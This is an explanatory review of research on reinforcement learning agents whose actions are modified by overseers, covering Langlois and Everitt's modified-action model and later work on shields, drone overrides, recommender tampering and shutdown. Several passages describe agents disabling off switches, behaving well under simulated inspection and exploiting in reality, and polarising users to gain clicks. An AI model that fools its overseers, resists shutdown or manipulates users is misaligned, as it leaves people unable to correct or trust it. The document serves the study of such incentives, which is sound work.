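# The reception and influence of Eric Langlois's work on reinforcement learning agents whose actions are modified

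## What did Langlois and Everitt show?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment and takes an action. After each action, the environment returns a new state and a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) so that the agent receives more reward. The standard theory assumes that the action the policy chooses is the action that happens. In practice, a human overseer may take over the controls, or a damaged motor may no longer carry out the chosen action. An agent that keeps learning under those conditions may learn to get around the overseer, or it may act as if there were no overseer.

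Eric Langlois was affiliated with the AI company DeepMind, the University of Toronto and the city's Vector Institute when *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* appeared in May 2021. He was still working on a doctorate at Toronto, judging by the dates in The Org's *Eric Langlois*. Two earlier works had found that interruptions distort what some algorithms learn but don't affect others, and the open question was why. Langlois and Everitt (2021) traced the difference to the equation that an algorithm solves in the long run. Some of these equations contain no term for the overseer, so an algorithm that solves one of them learns a policy that takes no account of the overseer.

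### Two earlier findings

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that gets more reward for fetching boxes from outside than for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and when it rains a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside. If the robot's algorithm counts those shutdowns as part of the task, the robot learns to stay indoors, which nobody intended. They propose modeling an interruption as a policy that the human temporarily imposes on the robot, rather than as part of the environment.

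With interruptions set up that way, they proved that Q-learning still converges to the policy that would be best if no interruption ever came again. Q-learning values an action by assuming that the best available action will follow it. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the action that actually comes next and lacks this guarantee. A slightly modified version, which they named Safe Sarsa, has it. They left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, can be fixed as easily.

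In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues, including Orseau and Langlois's later co-author Tom Everitt, tested neural-network agents on small two-dimensional grids. In one grid, the way to the goal leads through a tile where the agent has a 50% chance of being interrupted and held there until the episode ends. The agent can disable this off switch by taking a detour over a button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, ignored the button, while another algorithm, A2C, learned to press it. In a second grid, the agent can drink a flask of whisky, which gives it a small reward but then makes most of its moves random. Rainbow drank the whisky, but a version of Rainbow with Sarsa's update rule walked around the flask.

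Langlois and Everitt show that Leike and colleagues were wrong to attribute the pattern to the textbook distinction between on-policy and off-policy algorithms. The explanation is a natural one. An on-policy algorithm, such as Sarsa or A2C, learns the value of the policy it is following. An off-policy algorithm, such as Q-learning, can learn the best policy while following a different one, so occasional steering by somebody else should not affect the result.

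### The modified-action model

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of reinforcement learning. It consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, transition probabilities $P_S(s' \mid s,a)$ for reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards $\sum_t \gamma^t R_t$.

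Langlois and Everitt define a modified-action Markov decision process (MAMDP) as an MDP together with an action-selection function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, which gives the probability that action $a$ takes effect in state $s$, given that the agent's policy is $\pi$. They call $\pi$ the virtual policy. The empirical policy, $\dot{\pi}(a \mid s) = P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, is the distribution of actions that take effect. In an ordinary MDP, the two policies are the same.

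Take a car whose policy, near the edge of a road, gives probability 0.7 to driving on and 0.3 to braking, and a supervisor who hits the brake every time the car gets there. The virtual policy brakes with probability 0.3 and the empirical policy with probability 1. If the supervisor reacts only four times in five, the empirical probability of braking is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.86. Orseau and Armstrong's interruptions have this form. With $I(s)$ for the chance of an interruption and $\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}$ for the policy that the human imposes,

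$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s) = I(s)\,\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}(a \mid s) + (1 - I(s))\,\pi(a \mid s),$$

apart from an extra factor that keeps interruptions short of certainty while the agent is learning.

The new model covers more cases because $P_A$ takes the whole policy as its argument. A supervisor can run the policy in a simulator and decide based on the result, or inspect a neural network's hidden activations and let the agent proceed only if they look acceptable. $P_A$ also describes a faulty actuator, or the errors introduced when engineers compress a policy to fit small hardware.

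An agent that stands to lose reward from a modification can avoid this in two ways. It can steer towards states where modifications constrain it less, for example by hiding from the supervisor or disabling an off switch in advance. Langlois and Everitt say that an algorithm that favours such policies has an adversarial state incentive. The agent can also adopt a policy that does not trigger the modification now, for instance one that looks harmless to whoever inspects it. An algorithm that favours policies of this second kind has an adversarial policy incentive.

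They make the distinction precise with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show causal influence among decisions, chance events and rewards. In the diagram of a MAMDP, one arrow runs from $P_A$ to the policy, since what the algorithm learns may depend on the modification, and others run from $P_A$ to the actions. There is an incentive for the policy to respond to $P_A$ only if two paths run from $P_A$ to the same reward, one through the policy and one around it. If the paths meet before the one through the policy reaches a state, the diagram allows an adversarial policy incentive. If they meet at a state or later, it allows an adversarial state incentive.

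### What each kind of algorithm learns

Reinforcement learning algorithms pursue several different objectives. In an ordinary MDP the differences don't matter, because all of the objectives lead to an optimal policy, but in a MAMDP they can lead to different policies.

The most direct objective is to search for the policy with the highest expected return and treat everything between policy and reward as a black box. Evolution strategies work this way: they try variants of a policy, score each by the reward it collects, and move towards the ones that did well. The supervisor is part of the black box, so the search takes the supervisor into account. Proposition 1 states formally that a policy maximises reward in this sense exactly when it is optimal for the MAMDP, modifications included. An agent trained on this objective has both adversarial incentives.

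Black-box search is wasteful, however, and most algorithms speed up learning by using the step-by-step structure of an MDP. Q-learning estimates a quantity $Q(s,a)$, the return from action $a$ in state $s$ followed by the best possible behaviour, which satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P_S(s,a)} \Big[ \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \Big].$$

In each state, the policy then picks the action with the highest $Q$. The equation includes the reward function, the discount factor and the transition probabilities, but not $P_A$. On the left, $a$ is the action that took effect, whoever chose it. On the right, the maximum is over every action, including those a supervisor would never allow. Proposition 2 follows from this. It states that the solutions of the equation on a MAMDP are the optimal values and policies of the underlying MDP, without the modification.

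An agent trained with Q-learning can learn to ignore interference even under constant supervision. Suppose the policy calls for swerving, but the supervisor forces a stop, which earns a poor reward. Q-learning attributes that reward to stopping, so its estimate for swerving does not change and the policy still calls for swerving. If every action is executed in every state often enough during training, the agent converges on the policy that would be best without interference. The corresponding influence diagram has no arrow from $P_A$ to the actions, so it has no second path to the reward and neither adversarial incentive arises. For the same reason, a Q-learner will not learn to avoid damaging itself if the damage takes the form of a modification to its actions.

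Sarsa is less straightforward. It estimates the value of the current policy and keeps improving that policy, using

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P_S(s,a)} \, \mathbb{E}_{a'} \big[ Q(s',a') \big],$$

where $a'$ is the next action. In an MDP there is only one candidate for $a'$. In a MAMDP there are two, and Langlois and Everitt split the algorithm accordingly.

Virtual Sarsa draws $a'$ from the virtual policy, even if a different action is then executed in the environment. $P_A$ again drops out, and by Proposition 3 the solution is the same as Q-learning's. Orseau and Armstrong had already used this update in Safe Sarsa, but it now has a guarantee that covers modifications of any form.

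Empirical Sarsa uses the next action that took effect. According to Proposition 4, its $Q$ gives the true value of the policy as modified: if the supervisor will step in two moves from now, the estimate reflects it. But when the algorithm picks the action with the highest $Q$, it compares the actions as though each would go through if chosen. It therefore accounts for modifications in the future and overlooks the one that may be about to hit the present action. The result is an adversarial state incentive without an adversarial policy incentive. (The two demands can also conflict, in which case no policy satisfies both.)

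| Algorithm | Type | Adversarial state incentive | Adversarial policy incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategies | On-policy | Yes | Yes |
| Q-learning | Off-policy | No | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | On-policy | No | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | On-policy | Yes | No |

Three of these algorithms are on-policy, and each behaves differently. One of them, Virtual Sarsa, matches the off-policy learner exactly. So the on-policy/off-policy distinction that Leike and colleagues relied on does not predict how an algorithm responds to modifications. For the algorithms that learn a $Q$, the response can be predicted from whether the update uses the executed next action.

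In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike and colleagues had to restrict Rainbow to one-step updates, because with three-step updates it quickly learned to avoid the whisky. They called this partial on-policy behaviour. It is what one would expect from Langlois and Everitt's account, since a three-step update adds up rewards from the actions actually taken, including drunken ones.

### An overseer with a simulator

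To show how the algorithms differ in practice, Langlois and Everitt built a small environment called Simulation-Oversight. The agent first chooses whether to perform a task in simulation (Sim) or in reality (Real). One time in ten, the environment sends it to the other place, so that it gets some experience of both. The reward function contains a flaw that the agent can exploit in either place. In Sim, completing the task earns 0 and exploiting the flaw earns 1. In Real, completing the task earns 2 and exploiting the flaw earns 3. Aborting ends the episode with a reward of −3.

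A supervisor oversees only Real. When the agent arrives there, the supervisor runs the agent's policy in Sim, and if the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor forces the real one to abort. What happens in Real therefore depends on what the policy would do in Sim. Orseau and Armstrong's interruptions did not include this kind of dependence between states.

Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times, for $10^7$ steps each time. Every run of a given algorithm ended in the same policy. The undiscounted expected returns below follow from the rewards and the one-in-ten chance of a slip.

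| Policy | Heads for | In Sim | In Real | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Sim | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Honest policy, for comparison | Real | Complete | Complete | 1.8 |
| Evolution strategies | Real | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

A Q-learner reaches Real nine times in ten, where the supervisor catches it, and Sim once in ten, so its average return is 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6. Its own estimate for the same plan is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, because the equation includes the reward for an exploit that the supervisor never permits under that plan. The agent does sometimes receive this reward of 3 during training, because it makes some random choices then, and occasionally the simulated copy happens to behave and the real exploit goes through.

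Empirical Sarsa's estimates do include the forced abort. It values heading for Real at −2.6 and heading for Sim at 0.6, so it heads for Sim, where nobody is checking. It could earn 1.8 by completing the task in both places, but it would have to change its behaviour in Sim to improve what happens in Real. The algorithm can't discover this, because exploiting always looks better when Sim is considered alone. Evolution strategies evaluate whole policies, and they do find the connection between behaviour in Sim and the outcome in Real. Their policy behaves well in simulation and exploits in reality, which earns 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, the most that any policy can earn here.

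The training curves show that Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa began with the behaviour the supervisor wanted, because of how the program happened to break ties. They did the real task properly, for a return close to 2, but all of them then learned policies with lower returns. Evolution strategies needed orders of magnitude more data to reach their result.

Langlois and Everitt describe the winning policy as a kind of "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term. The agent gives up reward in the test so that the supervisor will release it into a setting where more is at stake. From this they conclude that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, which earn the least, are "arguably the most preferable agents". The supervisor catches them repeatedly, so anyone watching can see that the reward function needs repair. The policy that earns 2.7 gives no such sign, since the simulated agent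 behaves impeccably. The qualification "arguably" matters because a Q-learner in Real still attempts the exploit, and only the supervisor stops it. Its visible failures are useful if somebody reads them and corrects the reward, and if the override holds in the meantime.

An experiment in the paper's appendix isolates the policy incentive. The agent chooses once among three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, and the environment inverts its preferences, so the actions its policy gives low probability are the most likely to happen. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa put all their probability on the best action and earn −0.46 on average. Empirical Sarsa has no advantage here because there is no future state to steer towards. Evolution strategies learn to give most of their probability to the worst action and earn 0.55. Langlois and Everitt also test REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, which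 shifts the policy towards actions that brought reward. It splits its probability almost evenly between the two better actions and earns −0.54. This behaviour differs from that of all the other algorithms, and they leave it for future work to characterise.

### The off switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt then returned to the two grids from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, with some simplifications. They moved the off-switch interruption into a separate cell so that it would not depend on the episode's history. They also shrank the whisky grid to four cells by two and biased the drunken moves away from the goal, because unbiased random moves do little harm on such a small grid. After the agent drinks the whisky, a random move replaces the policy's choice nine times in ten.

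Agents trained with Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while those trained with Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch but avoided the whisky. From the designer's point of view, each algorithm produced the right behavior in only one of the two cases.

The main text reports 15 training runs for each agent and $10^8$ steps, while the appendix reports 10 runs of $10^7$ steps, all in agreement. Langlois's released code, *MAMDP Experiments*, also sets 10 runs for these grids. Virtual Sarsa's curve is less tidy than the summary suggests, because its probability of disabling the switch rises late in training. Langlois and Everitt attribute this rise to the fixed learning rate they used in that grid, having seen individual runs alternate between strategies.

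The theory predicts this mirror-image result. An overseer's interruption and a drunken stumble both make the agent's action differ from the one its policy chose, and the algorithm treats them the same way, so if it ignores one it also ignores the other. A designer can sometimes avoid this problem by deciding, case by case, whether the algorithm should treat an intervention as a modified action or as part of how the environment works. Such details had already mattered for Leike and colleagues, whose Rainbow agent ignored the off switch only after they changed the program to learn from the action the interruption imposed instead of the one the agent had proposed.

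Langlois and Everitt's results contradict the common assumption that reinforcement learning always produces agents that maximise reward. In Simulation-Oversight, Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa systematically fail to do so, however long they train. These algorithms gain efficiency by making assumptions about the structure of the world, and each learns a policy suited to the world it assumes, even if the real one differs. Langlois and Everitt propose that designers could make an agent easier to control by choosing an algorithm whose assumptions leave out the overseer, which would blind the agent to oversight.

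## Who has used the modified-action model, and for what?

Later authors have used the modified-action model more than the advice that came with it. Two works make substantial use of the model. *Discovering Agents* (2022) uses a modified-action Markov decision process (MAMDP) to test a method for detecting agents in a system. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to drones that see only part of the traffic around them. Neither work chooses an algorithm so that an agent will not take its overseer into account. Other authors summarise Langlois's paper or mention it in a list.

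### A worked example of causal analysis

*Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, a blog post by Everitt, Carey, Langlois and others in their research group, summarises the MAMDP as one application of causal influence diagrams. It gives each algorithm a diagram of what its update rule assumes. The diagram for Empirical Sarsa has a second policy node because the algorithm optimises the agent's actions separately rather than together. This matches the algorithm's failure to connect Sim with Real in Simulation-Oversight.

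A causal analysis of incentives can apply to agents that do not reason causally themselves, because only the analyst needs the causal diagrams. A tabular Q-learner stores a list of values and has no causal model of its supervisor, yet the training algorithm alone is enough to predict what it will learn. Everitt and colleagues conclude more generally from this case that choices in the design of an algorithm amount to causal assumptions, and that these assumptions determine the incentives.

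They also report that several other groups had by then adopted causal influence diagrams, and that one group used them to ask whether an unambitious agent has reason to break out of its box. The diagrams are older than the MAMDP and don't depend on it. A notice from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford has one line on the paper, in a list of the working group's publications.

*Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, devotes a short section to the MAMDP under the heading "User Interventions". It presents the model as a way to analyse what happens when engineers constrain a robot's actions, or when a human has to step in because nobody can specify the unsafe states formally. It then describes how the different algorithms respond. It mentions that black-box search disables the off switch, but omits that the agents which leave the switch alone also drink the whisky. The section closely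 follows the blog post, including its reason for drawing an arrow from $P_A$ to the policy. It is therefore better evidence that the blog post's summary circulated than that anyone outside the group had tried the model.

### A test case for detecting agents

*Discovering Agents* also comes from Everitt's research circle, but it addresses an earlier step in the analysis. Before anyone can identify incentives from a diagram, they have to know which nodes are decisions and which are rewards, and the paper proposes determining this by experiment.

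Its running example is a mouse that picks a direction, may slip, and either reaches the cheese or doesn't. Each variable is paired with a mechanism, which determines how the variable depends on its causes. An experimenter can intervene on these mechanisms, for instance by making the floor so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose. A mouse that wants cheese will then start choosing the other direction. If the experimenter cuts the choice off from everything it influences, the mouse no longer has a reason to adapt.

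To test whether one variable affects another, the method has the experimenter change the first, hold all the others fixed, and check whether the second responds. Repeating this for all pairs gives the causal graph. A variable counts as a decision if its mechanism adapts to changes elsewhere and stops adapting once the variable has no effects. A variable counts as a utility, something the agent values for itself, if the agent still adapts to it when it has no further effects.

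In the MAMDP test case, a human can override each of the agent's decisions $D_t$, so a decision affects the state only through $X_t$, the action that takes effect. The procedure correctly identifies the decisions and the utility, and it assigns the decisions to a single agent. It also finds a link from the mechanism of $X_1$ to the mechanism of $D_1$, which means that changing how the override works changes the agent's policy. This happens because an agent that ignored the override would generally lose reward.

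That link replaces an arrow in Langlois and Everitt's diagram. They had made the policy the decision node and drawn the arrow from $P_A$ to it as an information link. An information link normally means that the agent observes something before it chooses, so a reader could conclude that the agent sees whether its current action will be modified. *Discovering Agents* avoids this by keeping policies out of the ordinary graph. Each decision in that graph depends only on the state, and the override rule's influence on the policy appears only among the mechanisms. The new diagram clarifies the model but does not affect the propositions, which Langlois and Everitt derive from the algorithms' equations.

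However, the redrawn version leaves out something they cared about. The proof that the method works assumes that every agent responds optimally to its circumstances, including the override. Evolution strategies fit this description in Simulation-Oversight, but a Q-learner doesn't. As long as training still covers every action, changing the override rule doesn't change the Q-learner's final policy, so the link from override to decision would be missing. A Q-learner also changes its policy when the rewards change, even if its choices never take effect, because it learns from whatever the supervisor does. The method requires such responses to stop once a variable has no effects, so taken literally, it would not classify the Q-learner's choices as decisions.

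*Discovering Agents* lists Langlois and Everitt's paper among applications of graphical incentive analysis whose reliability it questions, because one diagram can describe two different systems. For example, a recommender might maximise the clicks predicted by a model of its user. If engineers fitted the model to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations changes the predictions and therefore the recommender's policy. If they built the model some other way, this need not happen, but the diagram is the same. *Discovering Agents* proposes trusting the graphical analysis only when no mechanism, apart from those of the decisions, depends on another mechanism.

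A supervisor who always brakes at the edge of the road meets that condition, but one who first runs the policy in a simulator does not, because the override then depends on the policy. The doubt applies to the conclusions they draw from the diagrams, not to Propositions 1 to 4 or the experiments.

### Shields

Replacing an agent's actions is routine in safe reinforcement learning, which aims to avoid harm during training and use. This is usually done by a shield, a program that checks each action the agent proposes and substitutes a safe one if necessary. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) described such a shield before the MAMDP existed. The agent does not need to know that the shield is there. Because the shield replaces every unsafe action, the agent never has to learn to avoid proposing them, so the shield has to stay on after training.

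A shield of this kind is an action-selection function, so Langlois and Everitt's results apply to it. A Q-learner that credits each outcome to the executed action can therefore keep proposing actions that the shield blocks. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes agents that learn to avoid the actions a shield would have blocked, and suggests lifting the shield gradually as the agent's own policy becomes safe through learned constraints. Without those constraints or a penalty for being blocked, the Q-learner would have learned nothing from the shield, and lifting it would let the unsafe actions through.

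The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that when a shield is in use, the critic, which estimates values, should learn from the executed action and not only from the unsafe proposal. This advice is sound for the current step, but it doesn't specify which next action the critic should assume, which is the difference between Virtual Sarsa and Empirical Sarsa. An Empirical Sarsa critic would give the agent an incentive to avoid the shield wherever it reduces reward.

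### Drones after an override

Conrad and colleagues, at Cranfield University in England, have used the model most extensively. They study a drone, or unmanned aircraft system (UAS), that navigates traffic on its own until a remote pilot or an automatic collision-avoidance system briefly takes over. While Langlois and Everitt asked how such overrides affect the policy an agent learns, Conrad and colleagues ask how well a trained policy flies after it regains control, a moment they call handback.

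The difficulty comes from the policy's memory. The drone's sensors give it incomplete and delayed information, so its policy uses a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of the past, called the hidden state, from one step to the next. During an override, the network keeps running. The drone doesn't execute the network's proposed actions, but the hidden state still changes with observations from manoeuvres the network did not choose.

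To describe this, they take over $P_A$ and the distinction between virtual and empirical policies, and replace the state with the history $H_t$ of observations and actions so far:

$$\dot{\pi}_t(\bar{a} \mid H_t) = P_A(\bar{a} \mid \pi_t, H_t),$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the executed action. They call the result a partially observable MAMDP. They also allow for several supervisors and add a rule for when each one hands control back. In principle $P_A$ can still depend on the whole policy, as in the original. In their experiments, though, the executed action is simply the policy's own, or the supervisor's during an override, and no supervisor inspects or simulates the policy. What they use in practice is Orseau and Armstrong's kind of interruption, with an explicit ending.

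The simulated drone flies at constant speed across a square 20 metres wide and controls only how sharply it turns. Ten other aircraft move about the square, but the drone can track only the nearest three, and it sees its destination for five steps out of every 45. The task needs memory, since a policy without any succeeded about 10% of the time even with only three other aircraft.

They train the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method. PPO computes an advantage for each step, a measure of how much better things went than the critic predicted, and makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. An override would corrupt this. If a supervisor swerved and saved the drone, PPO would reinforce whatever the policy had proposed at that moment, perhaps flying straight on. Conrad and colleagues therefore set the advantage to zero on every overridden step,

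$$\tilde{A}_t = \mathbb{1}(m_t = 0)\,\hat{A}_t,$$

where $m_t = 0$ means that the policy is in control. The critic still learns from the overridden steps, and the hidden state still passes through them.

The masking prevents misplaced credit, but the critic still predicts returns with future overrides included, much as Empirical Sarsa does, so the agent could have an adversarial state incentive. The drone had little chance to act on one because the training schedule started each override at random, regardless of what the drone did. The experiments therefore don't show whether this training method produces agents that evade their supervisors.

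To measure the harm, they fly each scenario twice from the same starting conditions and random seed. The policy flies the reference run alone, and in the other run a supervisor takes over for 10 or 20 steps (one or two seconds). They run 500 pairs per setting. A pair counts as a post-interruption collision if only the interrupted drone crashes after the policy regains control, and as an interruption-induced failure if only the reference drone completes its mission. To avoid blaming the policy for a supervisor's mistakes, they discard pairs with a crash during the override or in the 15 steps after it.

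An override also changes the drone's position, which could explain the harm without any damage to its memory. To separate the two effects, Conrad and colleagues copy the interrupted drone's hidden state into the reference drone at the moment of handback, leaving the reference drone's position and current observation unchanged. The collision rate rises by 4.6%, so altered memory causes some of the harm by itself, though they attribute part of the total to the changed flight path. The two effects also influence each other, because altered memory changes the drone's commands, which change what it observes next and so what enters its memory.

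Long overrides do more harm than repeated short ones. In one comparison, four overrides of five steps caused about 30% of missions to fail that would otherwise have succeeded, while a single override of 20 steps caused 48% to fail. Three overrides of ten steps caused about 35% to fail, although they lasted longer in total than the single override. Wiping the memory when an override ended made collisions more frequent because it also discarded useful information.

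Giving the network information about the override did help. Conrad and colleagues add two inputs, the action the policy last proposed and a flag for whether a supervisor replaced it, and try three ways of connecting them. The first feeds the new inputs into the same memory as the observations, the second gives them a separate memory, and the third uses them to rescale the observations before they reach the memory. The strongest design cut post-interruption collisions by 74% and interruption-induced mission failures by 69%, with no loss of performance on uninterrupted flights. Across the three designs, the collision rate fell from 0.15 to between 0.04 and 0.06, and the failure rate from 0.23 to between 0.07 and 0.14. The standard network had also trained with overrides but did not receive the flag, so these improvements reflect both the extra information and the new designs.

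Those results come from overrides at scheduled times. In a more realistic test, a supervisor stepped in every time another aircraft came within two metres. The design with a separate memory failed at a rate of 0.47, and the other two at 0.24 and 0.29. The standard network had failed about as often as the separate-memory design in a similar test where the supervisor stepped in less reliably. In a test with a human operator at the controls and 40 flights per design, the failure rate fell from about 0.65 to between 0.21 and 0.25. There was only one operator, and Conrad and colleagues treat this test and the two-metre test as preliminary. They also call for more training seeds and three-dimensional flight.

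## What does it contribute to work on user tampering, corrigibility and shutdown?

The modified-action paper has contributed little to this work directly. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) trained a simulated recommender that learned to polarise its users. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) worked out what it takes for people to keep the ability to shut down an AI system. Neither paper cites the modified-action paper, but both cite *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), which Langlois co-wrote, and use its account of what an agent has reason to influence. This is true of both the 2021 version of the user tampering paper and the 2023 revision, in which the authors thank Everitt for comments.

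Langlois and Everitt's result is still relevant to both problems because it shows how a designer can remove one motive for resisting control. However, an agent without that motive may still manipulate people, break its own off switch as a side effect, or leave its overseer uninformed.

### Tests for incentives

*Agent Incentives* gives two tests for analysing a causal influence diagram. One finds the variables that an optimal decision responds to. In the paper's example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects the grade, so the best prediction responds to race even though race is not an input. The best prediction can ignore gender, which is an input but carries no information about grades in this example.

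A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy would, in some circumstances, decide differently if that variable were set to another value. To test for one, the analyst starts with a diagram of the decision problem and deletes the arrows into the decision from observations that add nothing useful to the others. If a directed path still runs from the variable to the decision, the diagram allows a response incentive. Langlois and Everitt applied this idea to the override rule $P_A$.

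The other test finds the variables that an agent has reason to influence. There is an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$ if, for every optimal policy, some alternative decision $d$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D\big] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\mathcal{U} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D\big].$$

Here $\mathcal{U}$ is the agent's total utility, $\mathbf{pa}^D$ is what it observes, and $X_d$ is the value $X$ would have taken under decision $d$. In other words, the agent's utility would change if $X$ alone took the value it would have had under a different decision. A diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to the utility. When a recommender chooses posts to maximise clicks, one such path runs from the posts through the user's opinions to the clicks.

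There can be no incentive without a path, but finding a path shows only that an incentive is possible. The tests also cover only one agent making one decision, a limit that *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) is meant to overcome. For a longer sequence of decisions, an analyst can treat the whole policy as a single decision or fix the later decisions in advance.

### A recommender that polarises its users

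Evans and Kasirzadeh point out that a recommender's record of clicks doesn't fully capture a user's interests and opinions. Suppose Alice and Bob have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she likes politics and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. The recommender has identical data on them, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs a separate variable for each user's interests and opinions. Recommendations change that variable, which affects later clicks, so there is an instrumental control incentive on it.

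To test whether an algorithm would act on the incentive, Evans and Kasirzadeh simulated an agent that makes 30 recommendations in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a reward for each click. The simulation has five users, two on the left, two on the right and one centrist. The strong-left user, for example, starts with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing item and a 0.1 chance for each of the other two kinds. Each item from the opposing side multiplies a partisan user's chance of clicking on items from their own side by between 1.01 and 1.10, up to a ceiling of 0.75. They based this effect loosely on research on social media and call it a significant simplification.

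They trained the agent with tabular Q-learning and ran 10,000 evaluation episodes for each user. With a left-wing user, the agent spent roughly the first quarter of the episode trying centrist and left-wing items to identify the user. In the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing items, which the user seldom clicked on. In the remaining half, it showed mostly left-wing items to the user, who was now more partisan. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With the centrist, it largely followed the user's existing tastes because it had no way to polarise them. The same three phases appeared with four users who were not in the training data.

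By a rough calculation, 30 left-wing recommendations to the strong-left user would bring 12 clicks on average. If the agent shows 11 right-wing items first, the chance that the user clicks a left-wing item rises from 0.40 to about 0.72, assuming the average factor, and the episode brings nearly 15 clicks.

The gain was less impressive in practice, because the agent first had to identify the user. A simple baseline earned a similar reward by recommending at random for the first third of the episode and then staying with whichever source had done best. The baseline polarised users only by chance. Evans and Kasirzadeh find this worrying, because repeated training kept producing the tampering policy even though a much less manipulative one did about as well.

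The same algorithm left the off switch alone in Langlois and Everitt's experiments. Evans and Kasirzadeh don't discuss overrides, but these work differently from recommendations. An override acts through $P_A$, which Q-learning leaves out, while a recommendation changes the user's opinions through the transition probabilities $P_S$, which Q-learning takes into account. In the simulation, the state records how many items the agent has shown from each source and how many the user clicked on. After a run of right-wing items, a left-wing user is in a state where left-wing items earn more clicks, and Q-learning credits part of that gain to the earlier right-wing items.

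Suppose a moderator replaced most of the polarising items before the user saw them. A Q-learner that observed the effects of the few that got through would keep proposing polarising items. It would have no incentive to disguise them from the moderator, which would make the problem easier to spot, but any item the moderator missed would still affect the user.

Evans and Kasirzadeh chose tabular Q-learning because, unlike deep Q-learning, which uses a neural network, it provably converges to the best policy. That guarantee requires the state to contain everything relevant to what happens next. Here the state omits the user's opinions, which the agent has to infer from clicks, so the guarantee holds only approximately. The experiment shows that Q-learning can find a manipulative policy, but not that this policy is optimal. It also provides little evidence about how real users behave, and in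 the 2023 revision Evans and Kasirzadeh call for more realistic simulations and tests with deep Q-learning.

### Is ignoring an override enough for safe shutdown?

Carey and Everitt's main example is a future chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. The chatbot could steer the conversation so that the person never asks it to stop, or open a new window after the person has asked. In their model, the agent makes a decision, the human either requests shutdown ($H=0$) or does not, and the agent then makes a second decision. After that, the system, including any subagents it has created, either shuts down ($S=0$) or continues. The human receives utility $U$, where zero is neutral.

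They call a policy $\pi$ shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** a request always leads to shutdown, or formally $P^\pi(S=0 \mid \mathrm{do}(H=0)) = 1$. The "do" means that the request comes from an outside intervention, so the agent must obey even requests it would never normally receive.
- **Vigilance:** the human requests shutdown whenever, given what they can observe, continuing has a lower expected utility than stopping. The agent must ensure that this holds with probability 1.
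- **Caution:** shutting the agent down would not leave the human worse off than neutral in expectation, or $\mathbb{E}^\pi[U_{S=0}] \ge 0$. This rules out an agent that avoids shutdown by making itself indispensable.

Together the conditions guarantee that the human does not lose by using the agent. A vigilant human asks the agent to stop whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, and the agent stops. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping, and caution ensures that stopping is worth at least zero.

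A Q-learner that ignores overrides does poorly on this test. It stops only when it is forced to, as in the off-switch grid, and Carey and Everitt's model allows for forced shutdowns. But if the agent can choose whether to shut down, nobody is modifying its actions and Langlois and Everitt's result doesn't apply. The request is then part of the state, and the agent compares the reward for stopping with the reward for carrying on, which would lead the chatbot to carry on.

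Even a forced shutdown requires a working switch. A Q-learner learns the policy that would be best without overrides (Proposition 2), so it is indifferent to whether the switch works. It would therefore walk over the button that disables the switch if that button lay on the shortest path to the goal. It also has no reason to repair a broken switch or to avoid creating a subagent that the switch does not control.

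The result is mixed for vigilance. A Q-learner gains nothing by deceiving a supervisor to escape an override, which makes it easier for a human to be vigilant, as in Simulation-Oversight. But the agent also has no reason to inform anyone, and it may have other reasons to manipulate them. The chatbot's user is also its overseer. If people who grow attached to the chatbot talk to it for longer, a Q-learner will encourage the attachment to prolong conversations. The user may then stop asking it to shut down, even though avoiding shutdown played no part in what the agent learned.

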